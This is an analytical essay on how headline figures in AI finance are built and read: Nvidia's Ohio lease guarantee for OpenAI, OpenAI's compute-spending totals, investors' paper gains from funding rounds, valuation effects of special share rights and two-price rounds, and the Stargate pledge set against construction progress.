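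Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains from Nvidia's filing that the guarantee will cost Nvidia money only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then look for another tenant at the same price and, if it finds none, a buyer. Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall, up to the cap. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but might be unable to if it is insolvent. Dina describes the guarantee as a promise about the value of the buildings, like the one behind a car lease. Nvidia describes it more broadly, as also covering parts of the lease and power payments.

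OpenAI receives none of the $105 billion guarantee as cash, and Nvidia may never pay any of it. The guarantee is valuable because it makes loans possible. Adding it to the $30 billion investment and the stake in SB Energy gives $136.5 billion, which is more than the amount promised in the letter of intent but would be a poor measure of OpenAI's funding.

The deal is also the best evidence that a headline funding figure has limited influence on lenders. OpenAI had raised one of the largest funding rounds in history and had received tens of billions of dollars of it in cash, but the developer still needed a company with better credit to back a 20-year lease. A large round may get a lab into negotiations, but lenders on this scale look for a party they can legally pursue.

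### How share prices reacted

Nvidia's shares rose about 4% on the news of the letter of intent. The company was worth more than $4 trillion at the time, so its shareholders gained over $160 billion on paper, well above the most Nvidia might have invested. Shareholders also had reason to welcome the chip order promised in the same announcement, which analysts thought could bring in as much as $500 billion. Other AI infrastructure shares rose too, so part of the gain may have reflected enthusiasm for the whole industry.

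The effect of the retreat is harder to measure because the news came out in stages. Nvidia's warning in the filing and Kress's remarks had already prepared investors for a smaller deal. Bloomberg relayed the Journal's report on a Friday evening, after the stock market had closed. Before it reopened, Huang called the report of his unhappiness with OpenAI "nonsense", promised what might be Nvidia's largest investment ever, and denied that the $100 billion was a commitment. Monday's share price reflected all of this news, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of losing the $100 billion.

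Investors' reaction to the Ohio guarantee was easier to interpret. In July 2026 the Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion, and according to Hong, the shares fell by about 4.5% during the day. Nvidia later cut the figure, which the Journal attributed to investors' concerns about the company's exposure. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* attributed the cut to the share price itself. That is plausible but unproven, because the companies were still negotiating and could have reduced the sum for other reasons. A supplier's shareholders evidently don't welcome every large number, since Nvidia's liked a plan that came with a huge order but disliked a liability that might one day cost more than the original investment.

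Suppliers' share prices also react to news about OpenAI's ability to pay. In April 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI had missed revenue targets and that its finance chief had warned colleagues about funding future computing contracts, claims that OpenAI's leaders called "ridiculous". Shares in Oracle, CoreWeave, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD all fell (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*). The Nasdaq 100 index also lost about 1.5% that day, so the news may not explain the whole drop.

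In October, a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating, triggered a fall in share prices. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records falls of 8% at CoreWeave, 6% at Oracle and 3% at Nvidia. Much of the apparent shortfall arose because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upwards to match how Anthropic counts its sales. CoreWeave and Oracle rent capacity to OpenAI, and their larger falls are consistent with investors worrying about whether OpenAI could pay them. But Intel also fell 6%, so investors may have been selling AI-related shares more generally.

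### From $1.4 trillion to $600 billion

OpenAI's spending plans also include very large numbers, which are even harder to compare than its funding rounds. In late October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put OpenAI's commitments at about 30 gigawatts, with a "total cost of ownership" of about $1.4 trillion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*). He spread the sum "over the next 8 years" in a quoted post (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). In February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*).

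OpenAI's $1.4 trillion figure runs to about 2033 and its $600 billion target only to 2030, so the 57% difference between them overstates the cut. HSBC expected OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs to reach $792 billion by 2030 and $1.4 trillion by 2033, Fortune (2025) reported. Against $792 billion, a target of $600 billion is a reduction of 24%. If HSBC's timing is roughly right, the shorter period accounts for about three quarters of the apparent $800 billion cut.

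The two numbers may also cover different things. Altman's $1.4 trillion works out at about $47 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the cost of building one; techpartner.news' *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* put that cost at more than $40 billion. His total therefore looks like the full cost of the data centres and their chips, whoever pays for them. The $600 billion was OpenAI's own planned spending. A tenant with a 20-year lease will have paid only a small part of a building's cost by 2030, so OpenAI could report a lower number without giving up any sites. It may also have made cuts, but the two totals alone aren't enough to tell.

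| Stated or reported | Amount | Period | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October and November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Total cost of ownership of about 30 gigawatts |
| November 2025 (HSBC's estimate) | $792 billion | Late 2025 to 2030 | Cloud and AI infrastructure costs |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Planned compute spending |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | To 2030 | Projected compute spending |
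| September 2026 (from a July presentation) | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |

By July, OpenAI had reportedly raised its $600 billion target to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a company presentation from the same month put computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion, but cautions that the wider category could explain part of the increase. OpenAI had prepared that presentation for a computing deal, whereas the $600 billion figure was for investors. Investors were worried about overspending, and a supplier wants to hear about future demand, so OpenAI had a reason to stress different numbers to each. Its plans may also have grown in five months.

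A spending plan can raise doubts about whether a lab can pay for it, which a funding round is supposed to settle. In a podcast interview reported by Ma (2025), the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion.

The amount under contract is smaller than the 2025 total of $1.4 trillion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed deals for computing power, attributed $730.4 billion to OpenAI in November 2026, about half that total. Even this count is generous, because it takes contracts at face value and includes amounts described as "up to". Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. Anthropic, which disclosed its terms when preparing to list its shares, had $671.5 billion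 in contracts, and the tally lists about two thirds of that as non-cancellable. A supplier can rely much more on those non-cancellable contracts than on a larger total whose cancellation terms are unknown.

### Why suppliers welcome large numbers

A supplier's order backlog is work that customers have ordered but the supplier has not yet delivered. Shareholders treat it as a guide to future revenue, and lenders may lend against it. AIStockWire counts about $300 billion in contracts for Oracle, all from OpenAI under Stargate, the lab's main data centre programme. Cape Fear Advisors put the labs' commitments to Oracle at 9.9 times Oracle's annual revenue, and their commitments to SB Energy at 2,057 times SB Energy's. A developer with as little revenue as SB Energy can hardly borrow on its own record, so it depends on lenders' confidence in the lab that is its tenant.

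This gives suppliers a direct interest in a large funding figure for the lab. A backlog is worth only what the customer can pay, and every reported billion makes OpenAI look more able to pay Oracle. The lab also benefits when a famous supplier announces a large order. These figures can grow without either company saying anything false. When Nvidia announced the Ohio deal, it described an "opportunity" of roughly $600 billion in computing equipment through 2030 (a different sum from OpenAI's spending target of the same size). That count combined existing orders with planned ones, and the upper end assumed an extension in Ohio that Nvidia had not yet agreed to.

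Critics call these arrangements circular when a supplier finances its own customer. For example, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI rents computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. The research firm NewStreet estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments, which would leave OpenAI's customers, lenders and other investors to supply the other $25 billion.

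The estimate also affects how much others should infer from a supplier's investment. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the chips. Sales of $35 billion would leave it with $21 billion. Nvidia could then lose its $10 billion stake and come out $11 billion ahead, provided that OpenAI paid for the chips and that Nvidia would not otherwise have sold them. An investor with nothing to sell would lose the full $10 billion. An investment from Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's prospects than the same sum from such an investor. The difference shrinks when chips are scarce, because Nvidia could then sell them to someone else without investing anything.

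### The case that this is ordinary vendor finance

Suppliers in many industries help customers pay for their products, an arrangement called vendor finance. Car makers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers sometimes lend to airlines. Paying in stages is also a sensible way to fund large construction projects, because a backer can stop if the work stalls. Under the 2025 letter, if Nvidia had paid the same amount for each gigawatt and OpenAI had stopped after two, Nvidia would have invested $20 billion and kept the other $80 billion. On this view, "up to $100 billion" was a normal ceiling for a long project, and readers were wrong to treat it as a payment.

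Nvidia makes the narrower argument that its Ohio guarantee is not circular financing, because OpenAI will pay the lease and another tenant could use the site if OpenAI left. Both points have some force, but part of OpenAI's money came from Nvidia, and other tenants may be hardest to find in the conditions that would make OpenAI default, such as a general fall in demand for AI.

Critics worry that such deals resemble those of the late-1990s telecoms boom, when equipment makers lent heavily to their customers. According to Kahn, the financing that Cisco and Nortel had extended to customers exceeded 10% of their annual revenue just before the crash. Many borrowers then failed, leaving the suppliers with bad debts. NewStreet's estimate implies that a single $10 billion instalment to OpenAI would have equalled about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in its previous financial year, and the full $100 billion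 about 77%. Whether Nvidia's plan looked modest or alarming by comparison therefore depended on how many instalments it would actually pay. Nvidia was also buying shares rather than lending, and shares can lose their value but cannot default. The Ohio guarantee is closer to the telecoms loans, because Nvidia could have to pay if OpenAI failed.

OpenAI's revenue will largely determine which comparison proves right. The July presentation projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026. If OpenAI comes close to that, it should be able to pay its rent, and the guarantee will probably cost Nvidia nothing. If revenue falls far short, SB Energy will have to look for another tenant for a campus designed around a single customer.

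## Why do investors want a high number?

When a company sells a few new shares, it also sets a price for all the old ones. Investors who already own part of an AI lab can therefore record a large gain without selling anything when someone else buys a small stake at a high price.

Suppose an investor holds 10% of a company valued at $100 billion, a stake worth $10 billion. The company then sells new shares, equal to 1% of the enlarged total, at a post-money valuation of $300 billion. The buyer pays $3 billion, which is all the extra money the company has to spend on chips. The first investor now owns 9.9% of the company and records that stake at $29.7 billion, $19.7 billion more than before. Together, the old shareholders can mark up their stakes by $197 billion, about 66 times what the buyer paid.

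As with the engineer's shares earlier, the round shrinks every old stake by the fraction *F*/*V*, the new money divided by the post-money valuation. An investor who owned a share *s* of the company before the round therefore has a stake worth

*s*(1 − *F*/*V*) × *V* = *s*(*V* − *F*)

The term *V* − *F* is the pre-money valuation, $297 billion in this example. The size of the round therefore doesn't affect the old investor's recorded gain, unless raising more money changes the price.

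Anthropic's 2025 funding rounds raised the value of its earlier backers' stakes. *AI startup valuations are doubling and tripling within months* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March at a $61.5 billion valuation and $13 billion in September at $183 billion. The March investors had bought 5.7% of the company. If Anthropic issued no other shares in between, the September price made their stake worth about $9.7 billion, a gain of $6.2 billion in six months.

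A company can get a new valuation without raising money. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $500 billion in October through a tender offer, in which existing shareholders sell to new buyers and the company receives nothing. Shareholders sold $6.6 billion of shares, or 1.3% of the company, according to AllMind AI's *SoftBank up 2% after earnings beat*, an automated news summary.

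### A high price or a large round

A lab would like both a high price and a lot of money, but its investors often care more about one than the other. Suppose the company in the example could instead raise $60 billion, but only at a pre-money valuation of $200 billion, because it would have to sell to less enthusiastic buyers too. The old investor would then own 7.7% of the company instead of 9.9%, and would record the stake at $20 billion instead of $29.7 billion. If that investor wanted only a mark-up, it would prefer the $3 billion round.

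A supplier that invests in its customer may well prefer the $60 billion, since the customer will spend much of it on the supplier's products. In the quarter when Amazon made its first payment to OpenAI, the lab agreed to buy another $100 billion of cloud services from Amazon over eight years. Microsoft gains from a high share price as an owner and from a large round as a supplier. An opinion column in The Information pointed out that it owned 27% of OpenAI and had a $250 billion cloud contract with the lab.

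Investors can also promise large sums without much immediate effect on their accounts. By the end of June 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more under one strategic investment (Alphabet, 2026). It will pay in instalments through 2030 if the unnamed recipient meets operational and financial milestones. Alphabet recorded the agreement as a liability of $457 million, about 2% of the maximum. This figure is not a forecast of its payments, because Alphabet would receive shares or notes in return for the money.

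New investors normally want a low price, because they get more shares for their money. The exception is a buyer that already has a large stake. Suppose the company in the example is really worth only $100 billion, and the investor with 10% buys all the new shares for $3 billion. Before the deal, it had $3 billion in cash and a stake worth $10 billion. Afterwards, it owns 10.9% of a company worth $103 billion, a stake worth $11.2 billion, so it has lost about $1.8 billion. But when the stake is valued at the new price, the investor's books show a gain of $19.7 billion.

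SoftBank was in a similar position in 2025, when it already owned part of OpenAI and joined the buyers at a $500 billion valuation. This doesn't show that SoftBank overpaid. Less than five months later, Amazon and Nvidia agreed to invest at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, and neither had SoftBank's old stake to mark up.

Amazon has an interest in a higher OpenAI share price because its deal fixes the price of the $35 billion of shares it has yet to buy. If the share price doubled before it bought them, Amazon could pay $35 billion for shares worth $70 billion. But if OpenAI went public below the fixed price, Amazon would have to pay more than the market price.

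A high price also makes a later fall more likely. If the company in the example next raises money at a pre-money valuation of $200 billion, the old investor has to write down its stake from $29.7 billion to $19.8 billion. Investors call a funding round at a lower price than the last one a down round. The stake is still worth nearly twice the original $10 billion, and if the previous round had valued the company at $150 billion, the $200 billion valuation would have brought a gain. Down rounds can also trigger ratchets like the one at Square, which hurt shareholders without that protection. Garfinkle names the financial companies Chime and Klarna, which went public in 2025 at valuations well below their 2021 peaks, and warns that such falls make it harder to keep and recruit staff.

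An investor who has to report good results this year may want a high share price even if it peaks early, while one who plans to hold the shares for ten years has little to gain from an early peak.

### Gains without a sale

Funding rounds matter so much to listed investors partly because of an accounting rule. Alphabet carries most of its private holdings at cost and changes the value only when it observes a transaction in the same or similar shares of the company, or when the holding has otherwise lost value. Between rounds, a lab can double its revenue without Alphabet recording any gain. After a new round, Alphabet records all the growth at once, along with any overpricing.

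Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and the end of 2025, and on March 31, 2026 it valued the stake on its books at $74.2 billion, more than nine times the cost (Amazon, 2026). It invested through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and it leaves gains on the notes out of its reported profit until they convert. Its first-quarter pre-tax profit included $12.3 billion from a rise in Anthropic's share price and $4.5 billion from the conversion of some of the notes. It did not yet include another $36.3 billion of gains on the remaining notes.

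The second quarter, when Anthropic closed its $65 billion round, brought a much larger gain. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax, primarily from Anthropic, which was nearly twice the $27.5 billion it earned from its own operations. Its cash-flow statement subtracts the non-operating income because Amazon received no cash from it. In the following quarter, operating income rose 61% from a year earlier, but net income fell slightly. Amazon (2026) explained that the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic.

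Alphabet's gains were larger still, but harder to assign to a single company. It recorded a gain of $99.0 billion on its shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026, and had realised only $278 million of that, or 0.3%, by selling shares. For the first half of the year the gain was $135.9 billion, of which it had realised 0.6%. According to Fortune (2026), the second-quarter gains accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share and came mainly from Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June.

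Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its notes on these holdings. Private companies accounted for $77.4 billion of the quarter's gain, so Anthropic contributed at most about that much. Its contribution may be much lower, because the $77.4 billion may include gains on SpaceX, which was still private for most of the quarter.

SoftBank's results depend heavily on OpenAI. Its profit for July to September 2025 included a gain of ¥2.16 trillion (about $14 billion) on OpenAI, according to AllMind AI. It earned ¥1.83 trillion ($11.6 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026), and gains on OpenAI outweighed weak results elsewhere in its portfolio. 每经网 reported in a May headline that SoftBank's gains on OpenAI were $45 billion. That fits later figures, since a 13% stake at the $852 billion valuation is worth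 about $111 billion, $46 billion more than SoftBank has paid. The gain is on paper, because SoftBank has been adding to its stake.

| Investor | Period | Recorded gain before tax | Source of the gain | Realised by selling shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank | July to September 2025 | About $14 billion | OpenAI | None apparent |
| Amazon | January to March 2026 | $16.8 billion | Anthropic | None; price change and conversion of notes |
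| Amazon | April to June 2026 | $53.4 billion | Primarily Anthropic | None apparent; no cash received |
| Alphabet | April to June 2026 | $99.0 billion | All shareholdings, mainly Anthropic and SpaceX | $0.3 billion |

The gains can also reverse. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The loss may not have involved Anthropic, because Alphabet's SpaceX shares now change in value daily with the stock market, whereas its Anthropic stake normally changes in value only after a new transaction. SoftBank lost ¥1.1 trillion in the same quarter, after earning ¥2.5 trillion a year earlier. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, attributes SoftBank's loss to worries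 about its AI investments in general.

### What an unsold gain is good for

An investor can borrow against shares it has not sold. SoftBank sought a loan secured on its OpenAI stake, but lowered its target from $10 billion to $6 billion in May 2026, according to another 每经网 headline. Even the original target was less than a tenth of the stake's value at OpenAI's latest share price. Lenders usually lend much less than the recorded value of private shares because the shares are hard to sell quickly if the borrower defaults.

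A gain may also lift the investor's own share price. In February 2026 Jesse Sobelson, an analyst at the investment bank BTIG, estimated that OpenAI made up 30% of SoftBank's net asset value (its holdings minus its debts). According to The Edge Singapore, he suggested that OpenAI's next funding round could be a "catalyst" for SoftBank's shares by leading the company to revalue its stake. BTIG disclosed that it expected to receive or seek investment-banking fees from SoftBank within three months, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Despite the mark-ups, SoftBank's shares lost about a third of their value in the year to November.

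Mark-ups also help venture capital managers raise their next fund. A manager invests money from pension funds, university endowments and other backers in companies that may take ten years to be sold or go public. The manager usually wants to start another fund long before then, so potential backers have to judge the manager largely by the recorded value of the shares the fund still holds.

For example, suppose a fund has invested $500 million, including $50 million in an AI lab. The lab then raises money at ten times the price the fund paid, so the fund marks its stake up to $500 million. If its other investments are still worth the $450 million they cost, the manager can report holdings of $950 million, or 1.9 times the money invested, even though the fund has paid nothing back to its backers. Without the lab's new round, the multiple would have been 1.0.

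If a lab's higher valuation improves a fund manager's record and helps them raise a new $1 billion fund with a 2% annual fee, they collect $20 million a year. They keep that income even if the valuation later collapses. Experienced backers know this and usually also ask how much cash the earlier funds have returned, so the incentive should be strongest for young managers who have not yet sold any investments. The incentive explains why these managers would welcome a high valuation, but not how many backers a higher valuation wins over.

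### What special share rights do to a valuation

Post-money valuations can also overstate what companies are worth because, as at Square, the newest shares often carry rights that the others lack.

Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares and sells 10 new ones at $10 each, for a post-money valuation of $1,000. The new shares carry the right to be repaid before any others. The company is equally likely to be bought later for $1,400 or to fail and be sold for $60. In the good case, every share receives $14. In the bad case, the new investors take the whole $60, or $6 a share, and the other shareholders get nothing. On average, a new share is worth $10, the price the investors paid, but an ordinary share is worth $7. The whole company is worth (10 × $10) + (90 × $7) = $730, so the post-money valuation is 37% too high.

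In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) applied this reasoning to 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and used a model to value each class separately. Reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above the model's estimates of fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than 100% above.

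Some investors had much stronger protection than others. In a 2017 working paper on 135 unicorns, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 14% had guaranteed their recent investors a minimum return if the company went public, 24% let those investors veto a stock market listing at a low price, and 32% ranked them ahead of all other shareholders. Without such terms, 65 of the 135 companies would have been worth less than $1 billion. An earlier version, summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), covered 116 companies founded after 1994 and found that 53 lost their unicorn status, so the result did not depend on the 19 companies added later.

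The 48% estimate doesn't necessarily apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the study predates the AI boom and the excess depends on the terms each company gave its investors. Special shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a company goes public, so a right to be repaid first matters less for labs that expect to list soon, though a guaranteed return on listing would matter a great deal.

The method also can't detect hype, because it treats the price the newest investors paid for their own shares as fair and uses it to value the other shares. If investors in an AI lab overpay because they are too optimistic about AI, the overpayment adds to any excess from special terms.

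### Selling the same shares at two prices

Some AI start-ups get a higher valuation to announce by selling shares at two prices in the same round. The lead investor buys most of its shares at the lower price, then it or other investors buy a smaller number at a much higher price. The company announces the valuation based on the higher price. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, compares this to selling the same house twice in an afternoon at very different prices.

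Aaru, a start-up that simulates how people will behave as customers and voters, raised money in this way. The venture capital firm Redpoint bought most of its stake at a $450 million valuation and the rest at $1 billion, according to Eqvista's *AI startups are selling the same equity at two different prices*. Suppose, for illustration, that it invested $30 million at the lower valuation and $10 million at the higher one. It would then own about

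30/450 + 10/1,000 = 7.7%

of the company, for which it paid $40 million. That works out at an average valuation of about $520 million, barely half the announced figure.

If Redpoint then valued all its shares at the higher price, it would record them at about $77 million, nearly double what it paid, even though the business had not changed. An accountant should object, because the two purchases were part of one deal and the average price is better evidence of what the shares are worth. But staff, customers and rivals who see only the $1 billion figure cannot correct for this.

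An investor quoted by AIChief, a site retelling a TechCrunch report, said a huge headline number could scare other venture capitalists away from backing the company's competitors. Several investors told TechCrunch that until recently they had never seen a lead investor split its money between two valuations in one round. Wesley Chan, co-founder of the venture capital firm FPV Ventures, took this practice as a sign of a bubble.

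The practice still seems uncommon. Carta, a company that keeps shareholder records for start-ups, counted 20 such deals, according to the Foley & Lardner article. OpenAI's February round did not work this way, since Amazon's later shares have the same price as its first ones.

### The case that investors are not fooled

Professional investors can read the terms of a deal, and many are not misled by the headline number. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), analysts at the financial data company S&P Global, noted that Amazon's unusually large second-quarter profit "should be viewed in context" because of the gain on Anthropic. Amazon had reported the gain in the same list as its net income, so it was easy to find. The lead investor in a two-price round also knows exactly what it paid.

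But Gornall and Strebulaev wrote that even "sophisticated insiders" grossly misunderstand the financial structure of unicorns, as quoted in *Exploring the Intricacies of Venture Capital Valuations*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. An investor who understands the terms may still have little reason to correct a number that makes its own portfolio look more valuable.

Accounting rules provide another check. Alphabet's valuation methods include option-pricing models, which can allow for the special rights that Gornall and Strebulaev studied, rather than just multiplying its percentage of a company by the latest post-money valuation. Amazon reduces the value of its Anthropic notes because they are hard to sell. Outside auditors who examine the companies' annual accounts can test whether a sale took place and whether the model is reasonable, but they cannot independently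 know what a frontier lab will be worth in ten years. If a willing buyer has just paid a very high price, an auditor will usually have to accept that as evidence.

The best defence of the high valuations is that the businesses grew. Tom Biegala of the investment firm Bison Ventures told Garfinkle that the boom differed from that of 2021, when companies raised money without making real progress. Terrence Rohan of Otherwise Fund called the revenue growth of some AI companies "without precedent". Both men invest in start-ups and gain when valuations rise, but their claim holds for Anthropic, whose revenue grew faster than its valuation between the autumn of 2025 and the following summer. A large part of Amazon's gain therefore probably reflects a real increase in Anthropic's value.

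This defence is weaker for labs with little revenue. Biegala said investors were valuing some new AI model companies on the chance that they would become the next OpenAI or Anthropic. He expected that many would never justify their valuations and that some of their investors would lose money.

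## Why do governments welcome large figures, and do they act on them?

Unlike investors, who eventually have to write down shares they overpaid for, politicians who welcome an investment pledge seldom face a correction, because the pledge runs for years and few voters check how it turned out. In December 2024 Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, stood beside Donald Trump, then president-elect, and promised to invest $100 billion in the United States over four years. Trump asked him in front of the cameras to make it $200 billion, without asking for a particular factory or data centre. Son said he would try.

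### What each side gains

A large pledge lets a politician claim credit for jobs and national leadership long before either exists. The company making the pledge may hope for permits, electricity, tariff relief, or just the goodwill of officials who could later rule on its mergers and lawsuits.

AI companies import much of their hardware, so tariffs matter to them. In spring 2025 Meta raised its spending forecast partly because it expected data centre equipment to cost more, which Fortune linked to Trump's tariffs. That August, as Apple raised its American investment pledge to $600 billion, Trump announced plans for a 100% tariff on imported chips and promised to exempt companies that had committed to build in the United States. He said companies that failed to build would owe the tariff later. A company could therefore save money immediately by making a pledge, and would face any penalty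 for breaking it only years later.

Trump's executive order of July 2025 on data centre permits also rewards commitments. A project qualifies for faster federal treatment if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, so a company can qualify before spending anything. But the order gives no further advantage for promising $500 billion rather than $500 million, so any benefit from the larger figure would be goodwill. A project can also qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, so the developer of a large data centre has little need to name a sum.

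The sums politicians announce also tend to include spending that would have happened anyway. Suppose a company already plans to spend $80 billion on American data centres and $40 billion on wages and running costs over four years. After a meeting with the president, it decides to build another $10 billion of data centres and announces a $130 billion investment. Only $10 billion of that, about 8%, resulted from the meeting. If the company had changed nothing, it could still have announced $120 billion, and outsiders could not have told that none of it was new.

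### Stargate's $500 billion

Trump announced the Stargate Project at the White House on January 21, 2025, his second day in office, alongside Son, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Trump called it a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least" and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) was more cautious about the total, saying the company "intends to invest" it over four years, but promised to "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". It also promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs and American leadership in AI. The initial shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

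The plan predated the administration. According to a trade feature republished by BeBeez, OpenAI first wanted to build a $100 billion data centre with Microsoft, but the talks failed in 2024, and Trump's election revived the idea. Builders had started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in the spring of 2024. At the launch, however, representatives of the investors said the project was possible only because of Trump, DatacenterDynamics reported. They credited him with the whole total, including the campus already under construction. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) described the timing as taking "full advantage of the current political publicity frenzy".

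In return, the companies could hope for help with electricity. Trump had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and at the launch he promised to make it easy for them to build their own power plants. The offer was valuable because the wait to connect a data centre to the grid in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Ohio's biggest utility had stopped taking requests.

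Within hours, Elon Musk wrote, "They don't actually have the money," and added that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured" (Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025)). Altman denied it and invited him to visit the first site. Musk ran a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, so he had reasons to belittle the project, but he also held a White House job and was contradicting the president's announcement. He may well have been right about the cash SoftBank had set aside that day. As a forecast of SoftBank's ability to find money, the remark was badly wrong, since SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI. But that money bought shares in OpenAI, so it does not show that SoftBank put the promised sums into Stargate.

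The new company hardly got started. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told analysts in June 2025 that Stargate had not yet formed. A month later, according to Asianet Newsable, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate had not completed any deals and that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over terms. The Information reported that by February 2026 Stargate still had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI had tried to build sites by itself but could not get the loans.

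OpenAI then went back to its partners one at a time. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts and share the cost of any delays. In September it announced five more sites, which Lockwood lists as two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Ohio and "the Midwest". OpenAI missed its target of securing 10 gigawatts through Oracle and SoftBank by the end of the year and bought capacity from Amazon, Google and others to make up the difference.

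Construction was much further along than the state of the joint venture suggested. *OpenAI Stargate* (Epoch AI, 2026) used satellite images, permits and company statements, and found activity at all seven American sites. Epoch AI, a research group, first estimated Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, then halved that to 0.3 less than a week later. If specialists with satellite images can be wrong by a factor of two about one campus, a government official has little chance of judging the whole project from a press release.

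| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Construction began | Latest reported state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Spring 2024 | Partly operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Summer 2025 | Well under way; gas plant permitted in November 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Autumn 2025 | Under construction; power supply late |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Summer 2025 | No computers running in July 2026 |
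| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Early 2026 | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Autumn 2025 | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Autumn 2025 | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of what the seven sites will cost. In Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026), a campus that supplies 857 megawatts to its computers has a projected cost of $32.5 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 412 megawatts and $15.6 billion, which is the same rate. The capacities in the table include cooling and lighting, and at Milam and Shackelford County about 70% of the power reaches the computers. If that holds everywhere, the seven sites will deliver about 6.6 gigawatts to computers and cost

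6.6 × $38 billion ≈ $250 billion

which is half of the $500 billion. The promise to deploy $100 billion "immediately" looks weaker still. The $15.6 billion for Abilene leaves out whatever the partners have spent on the unfinished campuses, but most of those were at the stage of foundations or steel frames more than a year after the launch.

OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, could fill the gap. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives its eventual size as 10 gigawatts, and *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the campus alone could cost more than $500 billion. Only the first tenth is due by 2028, so very little of that spending would fall within Stargate's four years. A future politician could still add the full amount to Stargate's total and claim that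 investment had reached twice what was promised.

Stargate's progress in late 2026 depended on power and permits more than on the original pledge. At the New Mexico site, late electricity led Oracle to issue a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events outside its control delay a contract (GenK's *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate* (2026)). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) had projected in September that the site would reach full size at the end of 2028. On November 19, after a two-month pause in such permits, Texas approved 620 gas engines for the Shackelford County campus (Thomas, *Texas Clears the Way* (2026)). An earlier permit would have covered less than half of the power the site needs. The November approval came from the state, 22 months after the president had promised to make power easy to get.

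The January 2025 announcement described a company with $500 billion to invest, but the company never worked as described. The figure was also too high as a forecast of construction for OpenAI, though much closer to the truth than Musk's remark implied. Epoch AI judged in April that the full project was "more than pure ambition" and could still finish by 2029.

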